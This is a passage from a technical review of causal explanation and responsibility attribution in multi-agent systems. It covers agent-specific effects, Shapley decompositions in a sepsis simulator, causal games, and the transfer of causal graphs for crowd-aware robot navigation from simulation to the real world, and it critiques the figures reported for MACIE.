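The older tool for this job is the *path-specific effect*. The analyst chooses which arrows of the graph carry the change, and all other arrows carry the values from the recorded run. It is hard to decide whether the arrows from robot 1's action to the physical surroundings should carry the change. Suppose robot 1 could also have switched on a red light at robot 2's entrance, which would have made robot 2 take the detour. The following table gives the effect through robot 2 under each choice.

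| What robot 1 does instead | Total effect | Path-specific, surroundings left out | Path-specific, surroundings included | Agent-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a signal straight to robot 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches on the red light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits outside | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the analyst leaves out the surroundings, the light never comes on and robot 2 has nothing to respond to. If the analyst includes them, robot 2 gets the credit for robot 1's waiting, although robot 2 did nothing differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues give medical examples of both errors. When the surroundings are left out, a clinician who looks only at the patient, and not at the AI's recommendations, seems to transmit none of the effect of the AI's treatment. When they are included, a clinician who never overrides the AI can seem to transmit some of it. A path-specific effect can't separate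 these cases because it compares only two versions of the run.

Version 3 is artificial because robot 2 takes a detour for no reason it could observe. The agent-specific effect therefore shows how a past effect came about but doesn't predict how robot 2 would behave.

### Why a log can't settle it

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are not identifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. This is true even of the average effect over many runs, and even if the data include experiments. The chosen agents must respond to the state that the alternative action would have produced, while the environment continues from the state that the recorded action produced, and no run contains both states. The theorem excludes the trivial case of an outcome only one step later, when no agent has had time to respond.

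The effect is identifiable if every variable satisfies noise monotonicity in a known order and all the noise terms are independent. Triantafyllou and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state, so their result doesn't cover the junction where only one robot could see into the side aisle. They leave hidden confounders to future work.

Under these assumptions, a sampling program can estimate the effect:

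1. Draw noise values that are consistent with the recorded run.
2. Replay the run with the alternative action, let everyone respond, and save the actions.
3. Replay it with the recorded action, forcing the chosen agents to take their saved actions and all others to take their recorded ones.
4. Note whether the outcome *y* occurs.

After many repetitions (100 in the experiments), the program takes the share of replays that ended in *y* and subtracts 1 if *y* occurred in the recorded run, or 0 if it didn't. The estimate is unbiased if the assumed order of values is right.

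### Six agents and a simulated clinic

One experiment uses the six-agent network in which some wrong orders of values caused large errors. The agents try to finish with two agents at each of three end points, and each acts at random between 5% and 30% of the time. Triantafyllou and colleagues took 500 failed runs and selected 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They programmed the environment themselves, so they could compare the estimates with the true effects for all 31 combinations of responding agents.

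The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the agents' assumed rates of random action were off by up to five percentage points.

The other experiment adds a simulated clinician to Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 sets how often the clinician accepts. To give the clinician grounds for overriding, Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, which overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They then examined 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the patient's chance of survival by at least 0.8.

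At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. In those cases, the patient would probably have survived under the AI's original recommendation if the clinician had then acted as they would have after the alternative. Someone who looked only at the total effect might wrongly conclude that the AI had picked a poor treatment.

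The 40% applies only to failed runs in which one different action would almost certainly have saved the patient, so it isn't a rate for ordinary decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the effect through the clinician falls to zero as trust becomes complete, while the path-specific measure stays above zero. The zero follows from the definition, because a clinician who never overrides takes the same action in every version of the run. This confirms that the measure gives a sensible value when trust is complete, but it doesn't test the 40%.

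Nobody knows the right order of values for the sepsis simulator, but five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar trends. That test only checked whether the average pattern held, so its result is compatible with the large errors in the network, where each estimate was compared with the truth. The network result is more relevant to an engineer investigating one accident.

### Separating the agents from the environment

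Effects through different routes may not add up to the total effect, because they can overlap or one may work only in combination with another. For example, if the total effect is 0.8 and the effect through the clinician is 0.75, everything else didn't necessarily contribute 0.05. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore look for parts that do add up to the total.

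They begin by separating the agents from the environment. Suppose every agent copies its later actions from version 1 of the run, including the agent whose action we are asking about. Then

total effect = (outcome 3 − outcome 2) + (outcome 1 − outcome 3),

where the numbers refer to the three versions and each outcome is an average over the noise. The first bracket is the agents' part and the second is the environment's. The proof takes one line, because outcome 3 cancels.

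In one simulated case, a clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had ordered vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of that 0.82, 0.374 (46%) came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54%) came from the direct effect on the patient.

These percentages depend on a convention, which is that the formula always changes the agents' responses before the environment. Suppose robot 1 could have opened a door, and robot 2 would then have driven through it. In version 3, robot 2 drives at a closed door and can't get through, so the agents' part is 0 and the environment's part is 1. We could equally well change the environment first. Opening the door while robot 2 stays put would have no effect on the outcome, and letting robot 2 respond would then produce the whole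 effect, so the agents' part would be 1. Under the formula's convention, any effect that required both the new treatment and the new responses counts towards the 54%.

### Sharing the agents' part

To divide the agents' part among individuals, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group produces. The members join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for what their arrival adds. Since the credit depends on who joins first, the rule averages over all possible orders. With *n* agents, agent *j* gets

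φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S without *j*, and v(S) is what the group S achieves.

Suppose robot 1 moves 2 crates an hour alone, robot 2 moves 4 alone, and together they move 10.

| Order | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 joins first | 2 | 8 |
| Robot 2 joins first | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The credits of 4 and 6 add up to 10, but they aren't the amounts the team would lose if a robot broke down. The team would lose 6 crates an hour without robot 1 and 8 without robot 2.

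An agent's share of the credit differs most from the effect of removing it when agents are redundant. Suppose either of two robots can hold a door open on its own, and an open door counts as 1. Whichever robot joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a half. Yet if either robot is removed, the other still holds the door open. A half is a reasonable share of the credit, but the effect of removal is more useful to an operator deciding whether the team needs both robots.

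In the decomposition, an agent "joins" when its later actions change from the recorded ones to those it would have taken after the alternative action. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an agent that never adds anything gets zero, agents that always add the same amount get the same share, and a share depends only on what the agent adds and never falls when those additions grow. These conditions define a fair division but don't make the underlying counterfactuals more certain.

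Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rule on 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator. The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up, as they must by definition. The clinician's share fell to zero as the clinician's trust in the AI became complete.

In another test, two trained agents delivered objects in a simulated grid world, following instructions from a large language model planner. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The Shapley rule attributed all of the agents' share of the effect to that agent and none to the planner. The planner can't act on the environment directly, so changing its instructions has no effect while the agents'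 movements are kept as recorded. When their movements change, the new instructions have no additional effect.

This is consistent with the definition, but it would be a serious limitation in a warehouse where a central program directs the robots. If the program responded to a blocked aisle by sending every robot to the same exit, the agents' share of the resulting jam would be divided among the robots, and none would be attributed to the program. To account for the program's role, an engineer would have to ask what the robots would have done under different instructions.

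The program also divides the environment's part of the effect among time steps. Each step's share is proportional to how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about the environment's part. For the clinician at step 10, nearly all of it went to the patient's state at step 13. The counterfactual is hardest to predict there, but the treatment may have most of its effect at another step. In a deterministic environment, no step would get a share, however large the effect.

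The exact Shapley calculation needs an estimate for every possible group of agents, so the work doubles with each extra agent. With eight robots there are 255 groups, so at 100 samples per group, explaining one alternative action takes about 25,500 replays. Estimating only a sample of the groups reduces this number. Slow policies also make each replay take longer. In the grid world, the language model took up more than 90% of each replay's time.

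Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the shares to assign blame. In the sepsis case, they argue that the clinician could have foreseen the effect on the patient but perhaps not the AI's later responses, so the clinician should get 73.5% of the blame. That figure includes all of the environment's 54%, so it depends on the convention of changing the agents first. It would be safer to calculate the blame in both orders and report the range.

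### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and lawyers usually ask instead whether an action caused a particular event at all. Under the *but-for* test, a set of actions caused an event if the event would not have happened had those actions been different, and no smaller set of them passes the same test. The actions of the two robots holding the door pass only when taken together.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended this test by allowing the analyst to hold other actions at their recorded values. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that the extended test can give the wrong answer when agents observe one another's actions. A bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold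 the assassin's action fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that divides the actions in a but-for set according to what each agent knew. An action is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. If the information would have been different, the action is only a background condition, or *contingency*. Under this definition, the assassin's action is the only cause in the poisoning case.

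Hana Chockler and Halpern turn causes into *degrees of responsibility*. For each cause, they divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value over all causes. Each of the two robots at the door gets 1/2, the same as its Shapley share. The two measures differ for the crates. If the event is "the team moved 10 crates", either robot could have prevented it alone, so each has a responsibility of 1, while the Shapley shares are 4 and 6. Degrees of responsibility measure how close an agent was to being decisive, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

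The Chockler–Halpern measure also assigns less responsibility to an agent that would have repeated its mistake. Suppose a robot blocks an aisle and, if it hadn't, would have blocked it a minute later. Preventing the blockage would require changing two actions, so the robot's responsibility is 1/2. If the robot had no later chance to block the aisle, its responsibility would be 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting contingencies that involve the agent's own actions. They also average over all the causes of an event instead of using only one.

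They compared the definitions in a version of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. In most games, the Halpern–Pearl definition gave at least 13 causes, at least four of which violated the requirement that the cause and its contingency together be as small as possible. When these violations were corrected, the total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The choice of definition therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment can't show which definition is right, because people judge definitions by their intuitions about examples such as the poisoned wine, and the experiment had no human judges.

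Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets of actions grows exponentially. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) reduces this computation by using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising branches first.

### Influence on actions, and simulated traffic

Sometimes it is enough to know whether one agent changes another's behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by comparing the probability distribution over the second agent's action, given what the first agent did, with the average distribution over everything the first agent might have done instead.

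Suppose robot 1 signals half the time, and robot 2 takes the detour with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.1 otherwise. The average probability is 0.5, and the influence of a signal is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Jaques and colleagues used this number as an extra reward during training to encourage agents to coordinate. It is incomplete as an explanation because, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, it measures the effect on the other agent's action but not on the outcome. If the corridor were wide enough for both robots, the influence would still be 0.53 bits, but the effect on jams would be zero.

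*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method for explaining the decisions of self-driving cars. CEMA needs a model that can simulate traffic, but not a causal graph. To explain a lane change, it starts from a moment before the change and simulates many ways the traffic might have continued. If the car usually changes lanes when the vehicle ahead slows down and rarely does otherwise, the slow vehicle is a likely cause.

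This approach works well with many agents because it doesn't list the arrows between them. Unlike the Shapley method, it explains one car's decision and doesn't divide a joint outcome. Its explanations depend on how well the model predicts other drivers. The tests were in simulation and used a motion planner instead of a trained network.

### Do MACIE's numbers support its claims?

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines a causal graph, simulated counterfactuals and Shapley values in one program that also generates explanations in plain English. An agent's basic score is the actual outcome minus the average outcome when that agent acts at random. Weinberg claims that the program attributes outcomes to agents accurately and detects "emergent intelligence", where a team achieves more than the sum of its members.

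Weinberg describes a program that learns its graph with the PC algorithm or a neural alternative and then fits an equation to each variable. The fitted equations are random forests that explain between 62% and 78% of the variance, but Weinberg reports no learned graph and no test of any arrow. The basic score doesn't need a graph, because anyone with the simulator can compute it by replacing an agent with a random one and running the task again.

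The experiments cover 90 episodes of four small simulated tasks, each with two or three agents. The agents follow greedy rules with a preset level of skill. In the grid task, the more skilled agent got the higher score, 5.33 against 4.87, which supports the method. But many of the other numbers are inconsistent with the text or with one another.

Some of the contradictions concern whether agents helped or did harm. In a navigation task, the three agents' scores are −6.6, −9.4 and −10.5, which means random actions would have been better, but the text describes these scores as improvements. The discussion also says that all the agents in a traffic-light task contributed positively, although their scores are all negative.

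The measure of emergence has a deeper problem. The *synergy index* is

(team outcome − sum of solo outcomes) / (the larger of the two).

In the grid task, the team scored 7.69. It scored 2.36 when a random agent replaced agent 2, and 2.82 when one replaced agent 1. These two solo outcomes add up to 5.18, so the index should be (7.69 − 5.18) / 7.69, or about +0.33. Weinberg instead reports −0.099 and attributes the negative value to agents blocking each other.

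The two positive results, 0.461 for navigation and 0.335 for traffic lights, come from tasks where the team's outcome was negative. If both quantities in the formula are negative, the denominator is too, so the index is positive exactly when the team did worse than the sum. Weinberg, however, interprets 0.461 as meaning that the team did 46% better.

A separate score for pairs of agents has the wrong sign for every kind of task. The score is the pair's joint contribution minus the losses from removing each agent. For the two robots that move 2 and 4 crates alone and 10 together, this gives 10 − 6 − 8 = −4, which the program would describe as interference even though they move more crates by working together. Two robots that can each hold a door open alone would get +1, which it would describe as cooperation even though only one is needed.

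The Shapley values don't match the removal effects either. With two agents, switching from removal effects to Shapley values must change both scores by the same amount. In the crate example, both scores fall by 2, from 6 and 8 to 4 and 6. In the grid task, however, Weinberg reports that one score rises by 0.67, from 4.20 to 4.87, while the other falls by 0.47, from 5.80 to 5.33. Sampling error could explain this only if it were much larger than the 0.05 that Weinberg claims. The sampling was also unnecessary, because the program drew 12 to 15 groups of agents to save time when only four or eight different groups exist.

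Weinberg cites an average absolute score of 5.07, which varied little between repeated runs, as evidence of accuracy. But the size of a score doesn't show whether it is correct, and a program with a sign error will repeat the error on every run. None of the tasks had a known right answer. Running the program on a made-up team with known outcomes, such as the two crate-moving robots, would have exposed the reversed pair score.

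## Does an explanation hold when the other agents change their policies?

The counterfactuals in the last section let other agents respond to a change, but only by following the policies they already had. Anyone who predicts from a graph fitted to recorded behaviour also treats those policies as fixed mechanisms, like friction or battery wear. But people revise their policies, and so do robots that are still learning.

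### A junction where the effect changes sign

Suppose two robots often meet at a junction. Each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do, and they score as follows.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | −10 each | Robot 1 gets 2, robot 2 gets 0 |
| Robot 1 yields | Robot 1 gets 0, robot 2 gets 2 | −1 each |

In the log, robot 1 always yields and robot 2 always goes, so robot 1 scores 0. If robot 1 started going and robot 2's policy stayed fixed, they would collide and robot 1 would score −10. If robot 2 had learned to yield, robot 1 would score +2. The effect of robot 1's change therefore depends on whether robot 2's policy also changes, and the log contains no evidence about that because robot 2 does the same thing on every run.

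Robot 2 wouldn't switch to yielding at once. If robot 1 goes with probability q, robot 2 scores 2 − 12q on average by going and −(1 − q) by yielding. Yielding is better once q exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. If robot 2 estimates q from its last 100 meetings, it will switch after 24 collisions. By then robot 1 has lost 240 points, and it needs another 120 meetings to regain them. The explanation "Robot 1 yields because it would lose 10 points by going" is correct only for the first 24 meetings.

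### Putting policies into the graph

In 2021, Grimbly and colleagues knew of no research that combined graphical causal models with multi-agent RL. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of causal graphs with several decision-makers. In a *causal game*, some variables are decisions and some are utilities, the scores that agents try to maximise. A decision has no equation until its agent chooses a policy. A *structural causal game* also puts all randomness into noise terms, as an SCM does, so that it can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

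Hammond and colleagues then add a node for the mechanism behind each variable. For a decision, this node is a *policy node*, whose value is the rule the agent follows. For any other variable, it gives the variable's probabilities or scores. Arrows into a policy node show what would lead the agent to choose a different policy.

At the junction, each robot's scores have an arrow into its own policy node, and the two policy nodes have arrows into each other. Robot 2's scores have no arrow into robot 1's policy node because, given robot 2's policy, those scores don't affect robot 1's best choice. In an ordinary SCM, changing one mechanism does not change the others. Here, the arrows between the policy nodes mean that changing one robot's policy can change the other's, so the prediction of −10 can fail.

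The theory distinguishes two kinds of intervention:

- A *post-policy* intervention is one that the agents don't know about when they choose their policies. To compute its effect, solve the game first and then make the change.
- A *pre-policy* intervention is one that they do know about. Make the change first and then solve the game.

Solving the game usually means finding its Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The junction game has three equilibria. The table shows robot 1's score if someone makes it go.

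| Equilibrium before the change | Robot 2 doesn't know | Robot 2 knows |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 yields, robot 2 goes | −10 | 2 |
| Robot 1 goes, robot 2 yields | 2 | 2 |
| Each goes with probability 3/13 | −0.77 | 2 |

Hammond and colleagues point out that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in the order of events. If an engineer updates robot 1 overnight but robot 2's training never reflects the update, it is still a post-policy intervention for robot 2.

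*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases where only some agents know about the change. Suppose most of the robots that robot 1 meets have learned to yield to it, but a share v are visitors that still go. Robot 1 then averages 2 − 12v by going, so the change helps only if fewer than one in six of the robots it meets are visitors.

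Counterfactuals also need a noise model for any policy that acts at random. Suppose robot 2 goes with probability 3/13, and on Tuesday it went. Whether it would also have gone under a different policy depends on how the random choices under the two policies are related. Hammond and colleagues assume that a random choice under one policy carries no information about the choice under another. Noise monotonicity instead applies the same random draw under every policy. We can't tell from data which assumption is right.

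### A price ban that backfires

The paper's most detailed application is to home insurance in the UK, where firms attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal. The regulator proposed banning this practice and expected the ban to leave customers better off on average. Hammond and colleagues modeled two firms and one customer, using market data from 2013 to 2018.

Before the ban, both firms in the model charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. The firms know about the ban and change their prices in response. One charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because 28% of customers never switch and the rest lose £38 by switching. The average customer's benefit, after price and switching costs, falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72. The model is too simple to show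 what the real ban would do, but in it the firms' adaptation clearly reverses the expected benefit.

Another of its results, that the ban reduces switching as the regulator expected, is less secure. Before the ban, the model has equilibria in which 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch, and afterwards either 0% or 43.2% do. Hammond and colleagues weight the equilibria equally, get a fall from 36% to 21.6%, and count the expectation as confirmed. Equal weighting is convenient, but nothing in the market data supports it. Depending on which equilibria occur, the change could be anything from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2.

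### Which systems would adapt?

The arrows between policy nodes exist only if the agents adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, a frozen RL policy is generally not an agent, but the process that trains it is.

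An engineer could test for this by widening the road at the junction so that both robots can pass at once. Robot 1 will eventually stop yielding if it is still learning, but will keep yielding for no benefit if its policy is frozen.

Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into a procedure for discovering the whole graph. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter varies one, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the other changes. Further tests identify the agents' goals. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side 75% of the time, while the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese moves mostly to the left, the mouse learns to go left. The mouse would also adapt if the ice usually carried it the wrong way. It would not adapt to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, which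 shows that cheese is its goal and position is only a means of getting it.

The procedure provably finds the correct graph under several assumptions, one of which is that separate agents have separate utilities. When a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This seriously limits its use in robotics, because engineers often train teams on a shared reward.

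The assumptions also exclude a robot that goes in order to teach the other one to yield. Each agent must choose its best response to the other agents' current policies, and if robot 2 goes, robot 1's best response is to yield. The theory covers what happens if an engineer makes robot 1 go, but not a robot 1 that works out for itself that going will teach robot 2 to yield. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence others in this way.

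### What a robot's log leaves out

To use these theories, an engineer has to know the other agents' goals. A company knows the reward it trained its own robots on, but not the rewards of another company's robots or the priorities of a person with a trolley. Suppose robot 2 carries urgent medicine and loses 12 points, instead of 0, when it lets robot 1 through. Going is then its best choice whatever robot 1 does, so it will never learn to yield, and the effect of making robot 1 go stays at −10. The engineer could not learn this from the old log, which would be the same with either reward.

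The engineer also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. If someone widens the junction for a month and then narrows it again, either robot might end up as the one that yields. Hammond and colleagues report a set of answers, or the ends of a range. This reflects the uncertainty, but a set containing both −10 and 2 doesn't help anyone decide. Learning robots may also spend a long time away from any equilibrium, as in the 24 collisions, and the theory as applied here doesn't cover that period.

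Finally, the tests require interventions on mechanisms. An ordinary log contains many different actions but few deliberate changes of policy. Kenton and colleagues note that an experimenter must keep such a change in place over many episodes and let learning settle before measuring the new policies. Software updates could supply some of this evidence with little extra effort. If a company updates robot 1 while robot 2 is still learning, and nothing else changes, it can see from the following weeks' logs how robot 2 responds to robot 1's new policy.

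### Conventions between partners

Two robots that learn together at the junction may settle on either of two conventions. In some pairs the robot from the north always goes, while in others the robot from the south does. Either convention works perfectly within a pair that learned it, and the two robots average 1 point per meeting.

Now suppose half of the pairs have each convention, and a manager reassigns the robots at random. A quarter of the meetings are collisions, in another quarter both robots yield, and in the rest one goes and one yields. The average falls to

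0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.25.

Here the robots have new partners but keep their policies. An explanation such as "the southern robot yields because the other robot will go" was true of the old pair but may be false of the new one, even though the southern robot acts exactly as before. The same problem could arise with learned messages, such as those Meli and colleagues studied, because an agent from another training run would have no reason to interpret them in the same way.

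An engineer can use a simulator to check whether the graph's predictions depend on a convention the agents learned together. The engineer pairs the agent with partners from a different training run and tests the predictions again. Predictions that fail after the swap depended on the convention.

### Updating the graph as agents learn

The obvious remedy is to learn the graph again whenever policies change. Briglia and colleagues describe policy changes as a main difficulty of multi-agent learning, but their method learns each agent's graph only once, before the agents learn their task. The agents can follow any policy while collecting data for the graph.

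This order could do harm at the junction. Suppose both robots choose at random while they collect the data. Against a partner that goes half the time, going scores −4 on average and yielding scores −0.5. The tested filter removes any action that scores below the 25th percentile, so with two actions it would block going. Both robots would then yield at every meeting and score −1 each, and neither would collect evidence that going had become safe. Something similar may have contributed to the method's poor results in the narrow hallway. Learning the graphs again partway through training would test this.

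Castri, Mghames and Bellotto (2023), in *From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics*, propose a robot that relearns its graph every few minutes. The robot runs a causal discovery algorithm on its latest sensor data and compares the result with the stored graph. If the two agree, it plans experiments on the least certain arrows. If they disagree, it builds a new graph, reusing the arrows that still fit. It then deletes the raw data to save memory.

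The proposal includes no experiments and is designed for limited hardware and changing scenes, not for partners that learn. Two of its features would cause problems with such partners. First, when the robot merges an old graph with a new one, it keeps the arrows with the lowest p-values (a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link). If this means keeping each arrow's best result so far, false arrows will accumulate. At the usual 5% threshold, an arrow that doesn't exist has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. A real arrow that depended on a partner's old policy could also remain in the graph long after the partner had changed. Second, the robot deletes its data, so nobody can go back to find out when the change happened.

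Relearning also takes time. The line-following robot needed 400 steps with random shifts to measure the effect of its steering well. A partner that updates its policy every 50 steps never behaves the same way for that long. A company that runs all the robots can avoid some of this problem by logging the version number of every policy and using it as a simple policy node. An engineer can then pool the data on physical effects across versions while estimating each version's behaviour separately.

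### Is it enough to explain the frozen policies?

Many robots run policies that stay fixed between updates, so an engineer might argue that an explanation only needs to cover the policies now in use.

This reply is right for a past accident, because the explanation depends on how each robot would have responded that day, not on later retraining. It also works for predictions if every policy is frozen and the same robots keep meeting. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a system generally contains no agents, so the policy nodes have no arrows between them and an ordinary causal graph is enough. The graph must still include anything the policies remember. For example, a frozen network with memory may yield to a robot that has just cut it off, which looks like a change of policy if the log omits the memory.

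The reply fails when people share the space. Suppose a robot halts whenever someone comes within a metre. Once the staff learn that it always halts, they may stop waiting for it. The robot will then halt more often even though its software hasn't changed, and a graph fitted to data from the first week will underestimate the delays. Robots from another company pose a similar problem if that company updates them without notice.

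It also fails when the explanation guides the next update. At the junction, a graph of the frozen policies correctly predicts that robot 1 will lose 10 points by going tomorrow. But if the company will retrain robot 2 next month on logs in which robot 1 goes, it needs the prediction of 2 points, minus the points lost in collisions before then. The company could avoid those collisions by retraining robot 2 in a simulator before releasing robot 1's new policy.

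## Does a graph learned in simulation hold in the real world?

Retraining robot 2 in a simulator helps only if the simulated junction is enough like the real one. Likewise, a causal graph learned in a simulator holds for a real robot only if the simulation is enough like the real world. Real motors, floors and passers-by all differ from simulated ones, and roboticists call these differences the sim-to-real gap.

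### Same arrows, new numbers

The usual argument for carrying a graph across the gap relies on *structural invariance*, the assumption that the arrows stay the same between two settings while the numbers attached to them change. It has four premises:

1. The variables that matter in the simulator are also the ones that matter in the world.
2. The same arrows connect them. For example, a crowd slows a robot down in both places, because in both the robot has to avoid people.
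3. Everything else that differs is a matter of numbers, such as how much a crowd slows the robot down.
4. A short recording in the real building is enough to estimate the new numbers.

If all four hold, an engineer can keep the graph's arrows and re-estimate only their strengths, which usually takes far less data than finding the arrows.

The argument seems to work in *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022). Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned a causal model of failures in simulation and compared its predictions with the results of real robots stacking cubes and dropping spheres. The predicted probabilities of success matched fairly well without retraining, although success at stacking dropped off earlier on the real robots than in the model. Refitting can correct this kind of numerical error. They add that if their two robots had differed more, the model might have needed new variables,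 such as the type of gripper. In that case, the first premise would have been false and refitting would not have been enough.

### Two minutes of real data

Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, took a graph from simulated crowds to a physical TIAGo, a wheeled service robot. They worked in five steps:

1. They simulated two conference events, a poster session with queues along a corridor and a buffet with groups around food stations. The robot drove through each for an hour, using an ordinary route planner.
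2. A causal discovery algorithm for time series found the arrows. It treated time, place and unexpected obstacles as outside influences that nothing else in the graph can affect.
3. They staged both events with 20 volunteers and recorded two minutes of each at ten readings a second, tracking people with the robot's laser scanner.
4. They kept the arrows and replaced every probability table with frequencies from the real recording. The new probability of a dense crowd at a food station, for example, is the share of readings in which the crowd there was dense.
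5. The robot planned its routes with the new tables.

In the graph, time and place affect crowd density, density and obstacles affect the robot's speed, and speed and obstacles affect battery loss. The planner divides the building into waypoints. Moving from one waypoint to the next costs

distance + 10 × expected crowd density + 5 × expected battery loss,

and the planner picks the route with the lowest total. The following table compares it with a planner that minimises distance alone.

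| Event | Planner | Planned route | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster session | Shortest path | 21.47 m | 3 of 9 |
| Poster session | Causal | 36.79 m | 10 of 10 |
| Buffet | Shortest path | 19.18 m | 2 of 6 |
| Buffet | Causal | 30.58 m | 9 of 9 |

With the shortest-path planner, the robot drove into the crowd and aborted the run after 15.26 m at the poster session and 6.29 m at the buffet. The causal planner's routes were 71% and 59% longer, but the robot completed both. It also stayed more than 3.6 m from the centres of the groups, although that distance doesn't show how close it came to the people at the edges.

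Castri and colleagues state that refitting cut preparation time by about 98.4%, from an estimated two hours of recording plus six minutes of causal discovery to two minutes of recording. The two hours presumably cover both events, and recording both took four minutes, so 96.8% seems a fairer figure. Either way, the saving is large if two minutes are enough, but the time for the longer procedure is an estimate because nobody carried it out.

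### How much did the graph contribute?

The controller in this test was a planner, not an RL policy, so an engineer can read the reason for a detour directly from the planner's costs. The test checked whether a graph of the environment carries over from simulation to the real world and included no explanations of a learned policy.

The causal structure also had little to do in these runs. The planner's forecast of crowd density at place *v* and time *t* is

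E[density | do(time = *t*), place = *v*].

No arrow in the graph points into time, so setting the time gives the same answer as observing it. The forecast is the average density at that place and time, and any program with a table of those averages would make the same forecast. Setting and observing do give different answers for battery use, but battery use was negligible over such short runs. The results therefore show that a robot does better if it knows where crowds gather. To show that the causal graph helps, Castri and colleagues would have to compare it with a non-causal planner that has the same density table. They tested a socially aware planner in simulation, but they report hardware results only against a shortest-path planner.

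The hardware evidence is also thin because each planner ran only one route at each event, and Castri and colleagues leave a larger evaluation to future work. In simulation, they ran 200 trials per planner in each scenario. One scenario, an airport, was absent from the data used to learn the graph. After a two-minute refit, the causal planner beat both other planners there too. But the airport came from the same simulator, PeopleFlow, so it's hardly surprising that the same arrows still worked.

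PeopleFlow raises a deeper problem, which is that its designers wrote the dependencies that the algorithm later found. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2025), in *Causality-enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, describe a warehouse version in which a robot that isn't charging loses battery at the rate

(K_s + K_d × speed) × K_o.

K_s and K_d, the battery use when standing still and when moving, come from the manufacturer's figures for battery life. K_o is 1 normally and 3 when there is an unexpected obstacle, a value the researchers chose. They then used this equation and the rules for the crowd to work out which arrows to expect. In the conference study, the learned graph matched the expected one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on such data, but not that the same arrows would hold in a real building.

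The arrow from obstacles to battery loss matters most, because it makes obstacles a confounder of speed and battery loss. Castri and colleagues show in simulation that do(speed) predicts battery loss better than observed speed does, at every obstacle rate from 10% to 50%. On a real robot, the size of that advantage depends on whether obstacles increase battery use at a given speed. The hardware runs were too short to measure this.

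Other simulators have similar problems. *Crowd against the machine* (2021) describes one that favors the planner under test, because its pedestrians make decisions exactly as that planner assumes.

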